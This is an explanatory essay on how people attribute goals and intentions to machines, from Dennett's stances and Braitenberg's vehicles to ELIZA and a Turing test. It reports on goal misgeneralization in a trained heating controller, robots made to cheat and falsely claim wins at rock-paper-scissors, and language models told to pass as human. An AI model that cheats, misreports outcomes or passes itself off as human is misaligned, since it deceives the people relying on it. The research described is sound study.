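# Over-attribution of intentions and purposes to robots and software agents

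## What it means to read too much purpose into a machine

A vending machine releases a candy bar only after someone has put in the full price. A customer who is short may say, "It wants another ten cents." The computer scientist John McCarthy began *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) with a similar remark and asked when people are right, or almost right, to talk about machines this way. The vending machine has a coin counter and a latch, and nothing resembling a craving for money, but the next customer can still learn from the remark what to do.

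Over-attribution means crediting a machine with a purpose it lacks, crediting it with a richer or different purpose than it has, or being more certain of its purpose than the evidence allows. People may do this with robots, video game opponents, programs that learn by trial and error, and chatbots, where it is called the ELIZA effect after a chatbot from 1966. The remark about the vending machine is not obviously a case of over-attribution, and explaining why not is much of what makes the subject difficult. Judging an attribution excessive requires some standard for how much would have been right, and much of the research on robots takes that standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

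### One chess computer, three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance, which means predicting the move from physics by tracing the electrical input through every circuit until the machine prints a reply. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to do it. In practice, people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when a computer doesn't respond because it isn't plugged in.

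A player who takes the design stance relies on what the machine's parts are for and ignores the state of the circuits. With the program in hand, the player could work out the machine's move by following the instructions, either at the level of transistors and switches or at the level of the routines that generate and test strategies. The prediction will be right if the machine works as designed.

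A player who cannot follow the program can instead take the intentional stance, which treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The player works out which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess, the rules, and the information the computer has about the board, and then expects that move. This is riskier because it assumes that the program is well designed as well as that the machine is working, and any weakness in the program can make the prediction wrong. The method can still be very useful when it does not single out one move, because it can rule out most of the others. Dennett (1981) observed in *True Believers* that a typical position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

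Taking one stance does not make the others wrong. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing it.

### Whether "as if" is a mistake

For Dennett, the decision to treat the chess computer as an agent is pragmatic and "not intrinsically right or wrong". The player can speak of the computer's beliefs and desires or of its information store and goal specifications, and the calculation and the predicted move will be the same. On this view, a person who says that the computer wants to protect its queen is mistaken only if the resulting predictions are wrong.

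Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, accepted that people say things like "The thermostat perceives changes in the temperature" but denied that this proves anything about the machine. He considered such language a metaphor, and a natural one because tools are extensions of their users' purposes. He supported this view with the Chinese room argument. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English, receives strings of Chinese characters, matches them by shape and hands other strings back. The rules are so good that readers outside take the answers for those of a native speaker, yet the person understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing that this person lacks, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding. McCarthy replied that Searle had failed to distinguish the person from the process, because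 the set of rules may understand Chinese even though the person carrying them out does not.

That quarrel concerns whether a machine literally has a mind, and we can ask whether "it wants to protect its queen" predicts the next move without settling it. But the two questions are connected. By 1981 Dennett was arguing that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity by attributing beliefs and desires to it is a believer in the fullest sense. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, finds that view too dependent on the interpreter and treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency instead of as its definition. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more sceptical. They hold that a description in terms of goals may fit a system, but that the claim that it really has intentions would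 still need separate support. Some AI researchers have adopted the predictive test. Whether a false statement counts as strategic deception depends on what the model believes, so *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) needs a test for belief, and it credits a language model with a belief to the extent that doing so predicts the model's behaviour.

It is also unclear what ordinary speakers mean when they attribute mental states to robots. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, suggest that people may only treat robots as if they had mental states, and may not do so consistently. For example, a phone's owner may take its beep as a designed signal, then ask the voice assistant why it is so stupid. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts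 that anyone can attribute a mental state without committing to something about its reality. On Datteri's analysis, attributing a mental state already involves holding beliefs about the robot, and the useful question is which ones. A speaker who says "the robot wants the cup" may believe that the robot has a real desire, that something non-mental in the robot makes the sentence true, or that the sentence is true within a story, as with a cartoon character. The speaker may also have no view, or may use the sentence to make predictions without believing it.

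Datteri's distinctions complicate the evidence from every questionnaire on the intentional stance. People who say that a robot wants something are not necessarily mistaken, so counting them does not establish how many people are wrong.

### When an attribution goes too far

Some attributions of belief and desire explain nothing. Dennett's example is the lectern in a lecture room. Suppose it is a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and desires above all to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes the general point that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is warranted only where it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

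*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a sharper version, a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of those episodes and nothing else the animal does. "It wants food" describes a pattern that a chemical explanation would leave out. An ordinary thermostat does poorly by this standard, because the bending of a metal strip with temperature explains everything it does.

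In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) maintained, partly to provoke, that a thermostat has exactly three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, to keep the room OK. On his account, it has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. His rule was to ascribe the fewest beliefs that still account for the behaviour, so a stone has none. Dennett considered a list of about half a dozen beliefs and thought it already credited the thermostat with too much, since the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Connected to other sensors and switches, the same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. This leaves only a schema: something is too much one way or the other, so do such and such. As engineers add senses and abilities to the device, fewer interpretations fit it and a richer description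 becomes warranted.

With a standard of this sort, it is possible to separate three errors that often travel under one name.

A person can see a purpose where there is none. When McCarthy's house was once too hot upstairs, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold upstairs or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. The plumber found a stuck valve. Anyone who had blamed a false belief would have used a controller's aims to explain a problem caused by the valve. A cruder case is the user who cries "This terminal hates me!" and hits it. McCarthy called this silly, although he supported using mental language for machines.

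An observer can also attribute the wrong goal to a machine that has something like one. McCarthy quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and turn the blanket down. A buyer who assumes that the blanket works to keep the sleeper warm, and so puts the control on the radiator, will wake up cold because the device responds to the temperature at the control. The wrong goal is often richer than the right one. McCarthy also describes a store's billing computer that wants a customer to pay and so "intends to frighten" the customer with threatening letters. An observer who thinks the computer wants payment will expect more letters until the money arrives. Adding an intention to frighten suggests that the customer's fear makes a difference, but a program that prints letters by date has no record of anybody's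 fear.

Finally, a person can be too sure of a purpose, even a correct one. Visitors who spend an evening in a room that stays at 20 degrees may conclude that the thermostat is controlling that room. They may be right, but they would have seen the same thing if the sensor were in the hallway and the door had stood open all evening. A goal is underdetermined when other goals predict the same observed behaviour. Dennett allowed that two rival readings of a creature's beliefs and desires might fit about equally well, but he thought this possibility was negligible in practice for human beings, who are so complex that a radically different reading rarely fits. Simple machines lack that complexity, so very different readings can fit them, as with a thermostat that could equally run a water tank.

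The opposite error is missing a purpose that is there. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone but never see the broker as someone ordering 500 shares. They miss that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A person who resolved never to see purposes in machines would avoid the three errors above but would always be open to this one.

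### Purpose, human likeness and feeling

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, such as a face, a personality or a grudge, to something that is not human. Marchesi and colleagues stress that the intentional stance is narrower, a strategy for explaining and predicting behaviour by mental states. Dennett illustrates the difference with a distant planet whose inhabitants are nothing like humans. An explorer who works out what they need and what they can detect may predict their behaviour by treating them as rational agents, without supposing that they share any human pleasure or outlook. Dennett calls this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", in which the explorer carries over only the ideas of rationality, perception and action from human life.

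Psychologists call the underlying ability "mentalizing". In a panel that Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) convened for *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, 90 per cent of the experts agreed to define it as the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. This definition is too broad here because it covers emotions as well as knowledge and intentions. Freire and colleagues make the relevant distinction, between attributing agency, such as planning and self-control, and attributing experience, such as pain, pleasure or consciousness, so someone who credits a robot with a plan does not necessarily credit it with feelings.

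Most philosophers grant that something could have beliefs and desires without being conscious, though some disagree. *AI Wellbeing* supports the majority view with the example of visiting aliens, whom people could plausibly know to have beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. It also describes an opposing view, on which desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, so a machine that cannot feel cannot desire, however purposeful its behaviour. Even on that view, observers can be right or wrong about what the machine's behaviour tends to bring about.

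### Trained agents and the goals they pursue

Anyone unsure about a thermostat can open the case and see how it works. Some programs, however, are produced by training, and no one has written down what they aim at. A reinforcement-learning agent, for example, is a program trained by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Its designers write a reward function, the rule that assigns a number after each action, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that actions that led to high numbers become more likely. Training produces a policy, the learned rule for choosing an action in each situation. In many current agents the policy is a neural network, a large array of numeric settings from which nobody can simply read off an aim.

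Suppose engineers train a heating controller in a simulated house. It receives temperature readings from the living room and the hallway, and the reward function gives it a point for every minute that the living room is at 20 degrees. In the simulation, the door between the two is always open and their temperatures match. A policy that keeps the hallway at 20 degrees therefore earns as many points as one that keeps the living room at 20 degrees, so the reward does not favour the policy the engineers intended. The engineers then install the controller in a real house, and one evening the family shuts the door. If training happened to produce the hallway policy, the controller runs the boiler as competently as before and keeps the hallway at 20 degrees, but the living room gets cold.

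This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent behaves as intended in training but competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. The agent must still be competent, so a controller that began switching the boiler on and off at random would be a different kind of failure. The engineers' reward function was not at fault, since it rewarded the right room throughout. Reading the reward function is therefore not enough to determine what the trained agent pursues. Researchers have produced the same kind of failure in a video game, with an agent trained to reach a coin.

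"Goal" in this setting need not imply a mind. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that saying AI systems have goals is less controversial than saying they have beliefs, because people do not usually think goals of this kind require a mind. The controller has the hallway goal in the sense that we can use that goal to predict what it will do, whether the door is open or shut.

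A supervisor needs this kind of prediction to decide where to let a trained agent run, what to check and when to step in, because these decisions depend on situations that have not come up yet. A supervisor who has watched the controller for months with the doors open, and is certain that it keeps the living room warm, will predict its behavior correctly until the door closes. The right repair also depends on the goal. A supervisor who blames a faulty sensor will replace it without fixing the problem, because the controller needs further training in houses with closed doors. A supervisor who refuses on principle to speak of a machine's goals may have a complete log of boiler settings and still not notice that those settings kept the hallway at exactly 20 degrees all through the cold evening.

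## How simple movement rules make people see goals

People often attribute a goal to a machine after watching it move around a room or a screen for a few seconds, even if the rule behind the movement is as simple as a thermostat's. A thermostat, by contrast, works out of sight, and its owner has to compare temperatures to find out what it regulates.

### Movements that suggest a goal

Suppose a red circle slides across a screen and hits a green one, which then moves off. Viewers see a collision. If the green circle instead moves off just before the red one arrives, the circles look alive, even though the display has barely changed. The red one seems to want to catch the green one, and the green one seems to want to get away. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* uses these two displays to show how little it takes for people to see desires in a shape.

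The green circle in the later version starts moving without being touched, in response to another object some distance away. Changes of direction can have a similar effect. A shape that turns in open space has no obvious reason for turning, unlike a ball that hits a wall. If the turn takes it towards or away from something, viewers can use that thing to explain the turn. A shape that keeps approaching a moving object looks like a pursuer. In *Intentional Artifacts*, Terada, Shamoto and colleagues (2007) add "equifinality" to self-started and goal-directed movement. Equifinality means reaching the same end by different routes.

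*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes displays that the psychologist Albert Michotte made in the 1940s, in which one square moved quickly away from another that was approaching it. People saw both squares as alive and as having intentions, but the impression lasted only while the squares kept moving towards particular goals.

### Heider and Simmel's film

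The best-known evidence comes from *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944). The researchers made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. They animated the film by moving cardboard figures a short distance on a lit glass plate between exposures. They showed it twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women.

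They asked 34 of the women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The other 33 wrote about living beings, nearly always people, though two saw birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, the men fight, and the girl hides indoors until she and her companion can escape. Towards the end, even the geometrical report called the large triangle "He" and said it broke through the walls after "finding no opening".

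The experimenters told another 36 women to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. Because of that instruction, the women's agreement with each other is more informative than the fact that they all did so. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 of the 36 used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Thirty-three said the disc went into the house because it was afraid or wanted shelter, and half explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman.

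The remaining 44 viewers saw the film backwards and no longer agreed on what was happening. All but two still described human actions, but one saw a man struggling with Fate, another a prisoner and an executioner, and another parents quarrelling over a child.

Heider and Simmel used these differences to work out which cues viewers had relied on. One was timing. Viewers saw a blow when the large triangle reached the small one and stopped just as the small one started moving in the same direction. In the reversed film, the small triangle appeared to hit the large one. But whenever a figure and the door moved together, viewers saw the figure moving the door, whichever way the film ran. They had often seen the figures move alone but had never seen the door do so.

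Following was more ambiguous, because a figure behind another may be chasing it or following its lead. In the forward film, viewers had already seen the large triangle win the fight when it circled the house behind the other two, and almost all of them saw a chase. In the reversed film, the pair moves behind the large triangle. Of the nine viewers who said clearly who was responsible for the movement, four described the pair chasing the triangle and five described the triangle leading the pair, in one case as a businessman showing them a house.

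The motives viewers saw depended even more on context. A disc that enters a house can seem to be hiding, looking for something, or going where another figure has pushed it. "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves", Heider and Simmel wrote. Viewers inferred the motive from what the other figures did just before or after.

The figures had no desires, but people had moved them by hand, and the experimenters' list of scenes includes "T and t fight, T wins", where the letters stand for the two triangles. A viewer who reported a fight had noticed something the film-makers put there, so these 33 stories should not all be counted as errors. Heider and Simmel stated that they were not testing whether the answers were correct.

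*Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many later researchers also used this film, so it is unclear how much the findings depend on it. Varrier and Finn (2026) nevertheless describe the tendency to explain moving shapes by goals and beliefs as highly robust, and cite evidence that it holds across cultures. To find out whether people see more than is there, however, we need something whose movements follow a rule we know.

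### Braitenberg's vehicles

In *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described several small imaginary machines that follow simple movement rules but seem to have goals. One has a light sensor at each front corner and two wheels, each with its own motor. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, turning it faster when more light reaches the sensor.

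The rule is wheel speed = k × sensor reading, with k = 10 centimetres per second. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, and the left sensor reads 0.8 while the right sensor reads 0.4. The left sensor drives the right wheel at 10 × 0.8 = 8 centimetres per second, and the right sensor drives the left wheel at 10 × 0.4 = 4 centimetres per second. Because the right wheel moves faster, the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp.

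The rate of turning is the difference between the wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels. If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, this is (8 − 4) / 10 = 0.4 radians per second, or about 23 degrees per second. As the vehicle turns to face the lamp, the two readings become equal. When both are 0.9, both wheels turn at 9 centimetres per second and the vehicle drives straight. The light gets stronger as the vehicle approaches the lamp, so the vehicle speeds up until it hits the lamp. If someone carries the lamp slowly away, the vehicle follows.

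An observer would say that the vehicle is attacking the lamp, and Braitenberg called it aggressive. If we change only the wiring, connecting each sensor to the wheel on its own side instead of the opposite one, the same readings drive the left wheel at 8 and the right wheel at 4. The vehicle turns away from the lamp, slows as the light fades, and stops if it reaches complete darkness. Braitenberg called this vehicle a coward.

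The description "it is attacking the lamp" does fairly well on Dennett's predictive test. An observer can use it to predict that the vehicle will turn towards the lamp, speed up and follow if the lamp moves. It predicts badly in other situations. If someone throws a thick cloth over the lamp in a dark room, an attacker would carry on to where the lamp had been, but this vehicle stops because both sensors read zero. If there are two identical lamps at equal distances to the left and right, an attacker would pick one, but the vehicle drives straight at the gap between them because its sensors give equal readings. The observer has credited the vehicle with a richer purpose than it has, and would not discover the mistake by watching it for a few minutes with one lamp in plain view.

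Braitenberg drew a general lesson, which he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. Inventing a machine that behaves in an interesting way is easy, because the inventor only has to follow the consequences of the wiring, but working out the wiring by watching the machine is much harder, because many different mechanisms would produce the same behaviour. He added that observers who try to do this tend to overestimate how complicated the mechanism is.

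Braitenberg did not test this last claim, which is about human observers. Other researchers have since studied how people respond to machines and displays that follow simple rules.

### Reacting and facing

Terada and colleagues, at Gifu University in Japan, fitted an ordinary aluminium chair with two driven wheels and a computer. They first had 21 people meet the chair while an experimenter in another room steered it with a joystick, trying to get each person to sit at a particular spot. Afterwards they explained Dennett's three stances and asked the participants which one they had taken. Eleven chose the intentional stance, seven the design stance and three the physical stance. Those eleven were hardly over-attributing, since a person with a purpose was steering the chair.

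In a later experiment, a computer replaced the operator and generated a random sequence of simple movements, such as going forward, going back and rotating, each lasting one or two seconds. In one condition, the chair made the next movement half a second after a camera detected that the visitor had moved. In the other, it made a movement every five seconds, whatever the visitor did. Both conditions used the same sequence, and each visitor encountered both.

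Visitors said the chair that moved every five seconds was moving at random. They said the chair that reacted to them was running away so that they could not sit on it, or that it was coming towards them. They were more inclined to take the intentional stance towards the reactive chair, a statistically significant difference. When Terada and colleagues asked directly whether the movements had a purpose, 75 per cent said yes for the reactive chair and 44 per cent for the other, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.073).

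Visitors were right to feel that the reactive chair was responding to them, but they went too far when they said what it was trying to do, because a random sequence determined whether it moved forward or back. The amount of movement may explain some of the effect, since a visitor who kept moving could trigger the reactive chair more often than once every five seconds. Still, a large share of visitors, 44 per cent, saw a purpose in random movements made on a fixed timer.

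The direction a thing faces also matters. In another chair experiment, the chair stayed within two metres of eight visitors and kept turning to face them before it prompted them to sit. Six of them sat down, compared with two of the eight visitors whom the chair avoided facing. The visitors whom the chair had faced were more likely to feel that it was watching them, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the stance they took (p = 0.12).

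Gao, McCarthy and Scholl isolated the effect of facing direction in *The Wolfpack Effect* (2010). They filled a screen with small arrow-like darts that moved at random but always pointed at a moving disc. Although none of the darts was following the disc, together they looked like a pack hunting it. The impression went away when the darts pointed at right angles to the disc instead. When the darts pointed at the disc, viewers were also worse at detecting a shape that really was chasing it, and when they steered the disc themselves, they kept away from darts that faced it.

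van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2016), in *Animacy & Action*, obtained a similar result in a task where the darts did not matter at all. People used a cursor to collect dots of "food" that appeared one after another around the screen, and they did worse when the darts turned to face the cursor.

These results bear on whether people mean it when they say that a machine wants something. A viewer who writes that a triangle is angry may only be using a convenient phrase, but word choice can't as easily explain worse performance in a dot-collecting game. Still, the worse performance doesn't show that players believed the darts were after them, since people can flinch at a train in a film without believing it is real.

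Gao, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, propose that people quickly search the whole scene at once for movement that looks goal-directed, and that a separate, more selective process then makes a considered judgment about the intention behind it. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, model that kind of inference with a Bayesian method that works backwards from an agent's actions to the goal that would make them rational.

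### When people do not see a goal

People mostly do not find intentions in shapes that merely drift, so movement alone is not enough. The psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé helped develop short silent animations of a large red triangle and a small blue one, which Abell, Happé and Frith used in *Do triangles play tricks?* (2000). In some animations one triangle coaxes or tricks the other, and in others the triangles chase or fight. In a random condition, they drift or bounce off the sides without responding to each other. Viewers usually describe the random animations as floating or bouncing, with little or no mention of what the triangles want.

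This is good evidence against the idea that people see intentions in everything that moves. The random triangles do change direction, so a change of direction unrelated to anything else on the screen is evidently not enough. However, these animations are clear cases, because their makers designed the random ones to look aimless. Viewers also watch them in the same session as triangles that plainly interact, which may make the aimlessness easier to notice. The result could be fragile, since the darts in the wolfpack displays also moved randomly and only the way they pointed suggested a hunt. People's own state might also affect how readily they report an agent, and Maij and colleagues have used moving geometrical figures to test whether feeling threatened makes a difference.

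In *Interaction with a moving robot influences animacy perception* (2007), Ueda and Fukuda varied a physical robot's movement from random to reactive and compared people who only watched it with people who interacted with it. The less randomly the robot moved, the more alive it seemed. Very small movements can be enough if they look directed. *Robots are always social* (2019) describes a robot made of a ball rolling on a dome, and people consistently gave its gestures a social meaning. People have also seen automatic doors and a moving rubbish bin as willing or unwilling to interact.

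### A robot that mostly drove in circles

All these comparisons are between directed and undirected movement. A harder test is whether people can tell a robot that continually adjusts its behaviour from one with fixed reactions. Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019) ran this test in *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, using a ball-shaped toy robot modelled on BB-8 from *Star Wars*.

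The adaptive version kept updating its internal networks to make its past sensor readings as informative as possible about its future ones. This rewards varied experience that the robot can still predict, which is a crude mathematical stand-in for curiosity. The reactive version started with the same networks but never changed them. It drove mostly in circles of different sizes, and when it hit a wall it almost always turned left.

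Sixteen people spent about ten minutes with each version of the robot on a table with a hill, a pit and one open edge. They had to stop it from rolling off. Most had a background in computer science, and they rated their experience with robots at 4.3 out of 5 on average. Fourteen of them described the two versions differently. But only two mentioned that the reactive robot mostly went in circles, even though the experimenters had asked everyone to look for a strategy.

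The participants also rated both robots on eight qualities, including how intelligent, competent, warm and animal-like they seemed. None of the differences was statistically significant. Scheunemann and colleagues had expected the adaptive robot to seem more intelligent, but the reactive robot scored slightly higher. They suggest that the adaptive robot changed its behaviour so quickly that it looked erratic. The reactive robot was circling, so it rarely approached the open edge, and this made it seem more alert to some people.

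The experiment is an example of people inferring a quality from a side effect, but it supports only modest conclusions. Sixteen people are too few to establish that the two robots seemed equally intelligent. The experimenters had also told everyone that the robot's aim was to explore, so the participants did not come up with that goal themselves. The results suggest that once people have a goal in mind for a robot, they can mistake its fixed habit of turning left for a way of pursuing that goal.

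### A robot that cheats

A movement may also suggest a goal because of what it achieves. In *No Fair!!* (2010), Short, Hart and colleagues had people play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot at Yale. The robot played fairly with one group. With a second group, it announced that it had won three rounds that it had actually lost or tied. With a third, it did the same but also changed its hand to the winning gesture in those rounds.

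Hart, one of the experimenters, summarised the results for a class in *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. Players who got a fair game were bored. Those who heard only the false announcement thought the robot was malfunctioning. Those who saw it change its hand gesture said it was cheating, became more involved in the game and attributed more agency to it. We would expect a program that misread the players' hands to announce the wrong result, whereas changing the gesture turns a loss into a win.

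When a robot cheats, the outcome seems to affect whether people see it as an agent more than the cheating itself does. Yasuda and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Litoiu and colleagues (2015) had a robot cheat to win, lose or tie. People were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any of the other cases.

Yasuda and colleagues then tested whether other rude behaviour would have the same effect as cheating. Eighty people, 20 in each of four conditions, played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot. The first two times that it lost between rounds 11 and 20, the robot either changed its gesture to win, swore, insulted the player or, as a control, stretched its hand. Players spoke on average 35 per cent of all their words during those two rounds when the robot cheated, 15 per cent when it insulted them, 10 per cent when it swore and 7 per cent when it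 stretched its hand. In written answers after the game, players in the cheating condition attributed more agency, and more beliefs, intentions or desires, to the robot than players in the control condition did. They did not differ significantly on these measures from players whom it had insulted or sworn at, so it remains unclear whether cheating prompts such attributions more than other rude behaviour does. The coding was also generous, since its examples of treating the robot as an agent included "The robot is cute and full of tricks".

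In both the original experiment and this later one, a hidden person operated the robot, and the experimenters had it cheat to see how people would react. A player who concluded that the robot badly wanted to win should have expected it to keep cheating whenever it lost, but in the later experiment it cheated only twice and played the last ten rounds fairly.

People who only watch a cheating robot are less impressed. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed videos of the board game Battleship in which a human or a robot either played honestly or cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire. They analysed ratings from 179 people on a seven-point scale. Cheating raised the human's intentionality score from 5.02 to 5.81 but the robot's only from 4.91 to 5.29, although the difference between the increases was not quite significant (p = 0.09). When both played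 honestly, the robot scored almost as high as the human.

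## How conversation programs make people see understanding and intent

A conversation program produces its own words, whereas people who watch a shape or a robot have to put its supposed motive into words themselves. Even a very simple program can produce persuasive words. In *ELIZA*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1966) described a program he had written at MIT that conversed in typed English by rearranging the user's own sentences. Its patterns and replies came from a separate list of rules called a script. The script that made it famous, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions.

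### One reply, step by step

In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "My mother takes care of me", and ELIZA responds with a question about who else in the family takes care of the user. Weizenbaum printed the whole script with the paper, so we can trace how the program produced that question.

ELIZA scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a small dictionary of keywords. Keywords can have a rank, and the highest-ranked one in the sentence determines which rules the program tries first. In this sentence, that keyword is "my", with a rank of 2. If the user had typed "My computer takes care of me", the highest-ranked keyword would have been "computer", with a rank of 50, and ELIZA might have printed "Do computers worry you".

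During the same pass, the program swaps the pronouns, so the sentence becomes "your mother takes care of you". It then checks the result against a template for the keyword, `(0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0)`. A zero stands for any number of words, including none, and the fourth slot takes any word the script labels as a family member. The sentence matches, with "your" in slot 2, "mother" in slot 4, "takes care of you" in slot 5 and nothing in the other two. ELIZA takes the next reply on the list for that template, `WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5`, and replaces the number with the contents of slot 5.

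ELIZA works through the four replies on that list in order. It had answered the user's previous remark with the first, "Tell me more about your family", and it used the last two when the user went on to talk about a father. To someone reading the transcript, this fixed sequence looks like a therapist patiently exploring the family.

The user's last remark in the sample is "Bullies", which is not a keyword. When a remark contains no keyword, ELIZA can reply with one of four stock phrases, such as "Please go on", or with a sentence from a small memory. Whenever it picks "my" as the keyword to respond to, it also stores a reworded copy of the user's sentence in a queue. Twelve remarks earlier, the user had complained of coming at a boyfriend's insistence. ELIZA now printed its copy of that sentence, asking whether "that" had "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here".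 It would have printed the same question after an unrelated word such as "Bananas", but here the question reads as if the therapist had connected the boyfriend with bullies.

### What the user adds

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming ignorant. He imagined a patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears the psychiatrist reply, "Tell me about boats". The patient assumes that the reply has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. A travel agent who gave the same reply would seem odd. Someone talking to ELIZA supplies the purpose, knowledge and insight that its replies seem to imply.

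In the sample conversation, after a run of mild questions, the user tells ELIZA that it is not very aggressive and adds, "I think you don't want me to notice that". The user is crediting the program with a temperament and a wish to conceal it. ELIZA asks what makes the user think it is not very aggressive, a reply that could also come from a therapist who was hiding something.

Weizenbaum expected a strange reply to improve people's opinion of the program at first, because they would think of a more elaborate reason for it, but he expected this illusion to collapse once they had to make too many excuses. Strange replies are easy to produce. If "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick" follows "I am", ELIZA may reply "I am sorry to hear you are" and repeat the word. A user who types "I am sick of waiting" can therefore get the answer "I am sorry to hear you are sick". A charitable user might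 explain this answer by assuming that the therapist regards impatience as an illness.

Weizenbaum also supplied some of the understanding that users see in ELIZA. If a user complains that "everybody" hates them, ELIZA can respond with a question about who in particular, because Weizenbaum thought that people who talk about everybody usually have a specific person in mind. A user who finds that question shrewd is right, but the insight came from Weizenbaum, just as the fight in Heider and Simmel's film came from the film-makers.

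### What Weizenbaum saw, and the stories about it

In 1966, Weizenbaum reported that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not say how many there were or what they had been told beforehand. He did say that the program performed best when users were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist, which would have encouraged them to look for a therapist's purposes. He treated the question as open and asked what sort of experiment would test it rigorously. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he argued that how much understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that neither people nor machines can understand absolutely.

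Weizenbaum was much more alarmed in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* quotes his conclusion that very brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". People often illustrate this with a story about his secretary. In IEEE Spectrum's version, she had watched him build the program for months, yet insisted that he leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In a version by the chatbot developer Richard Wallace, reproduced by Seton Hill University, she was outraged to learn that he could read the logs.

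Both versions are anecdotes about one person, and neither records what she thought ELIZA was. People writing in a diary also want to be left alone, and we do not infer that they think the diary understands them. Alison Darcy, whose company makes a therapy chatbot, suggested to 99% Invisible that people who talk to such programs are often playing and not necessarily fooled. A listener who came across ELIZA in a school computing class in 1983 described something in between, saying that "part of me knew someone had programmed it" but that it also felt as if the computer understood.

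IEEE Spectrum credits Weizenbaum with naming the "ELIZA effect", although the term does not appear in his 1966 paper. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995). In *'The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers'*, Dillon (2019) quotes his description of people's tendency to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", especially words, that computers produce.

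Hofstadter worried more about AI researchers than about people who confided in ELIZA. In a passage that SUNY Oswego's *CCM* reproduces, he objects to saying that a program has made an analogy between heat and water when it does not know that water is wet. The program has matched two sparse data structures, and some of their labels happen to be spelled like English words. A scientist who reads the label "water" supplies the missing meaning, much as the patient does with the question about boats. Hofstadter thought the resulting hype was inadvertent. Dillon argues that he neglected its social consequences and the role of rhetoric, including the gender that Weizenbaum gave ELIZA by naming it after the heroine of *Pygmalion*.

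### ELIZA in a Turing test

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a rigorous experiment that included ELIZA, sixty years after Weizenbaum asked for one. In this version of Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and must say which is the person. The 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants took turns as the judge and as the person being judged, in games of up to five minutes.

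The machine was either ELIZA or one of three large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The experimenters told each model to convince the judge that it was human. In some games they also gave the model the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table gives the percentage of games in which judges chose the machine as the human.

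| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

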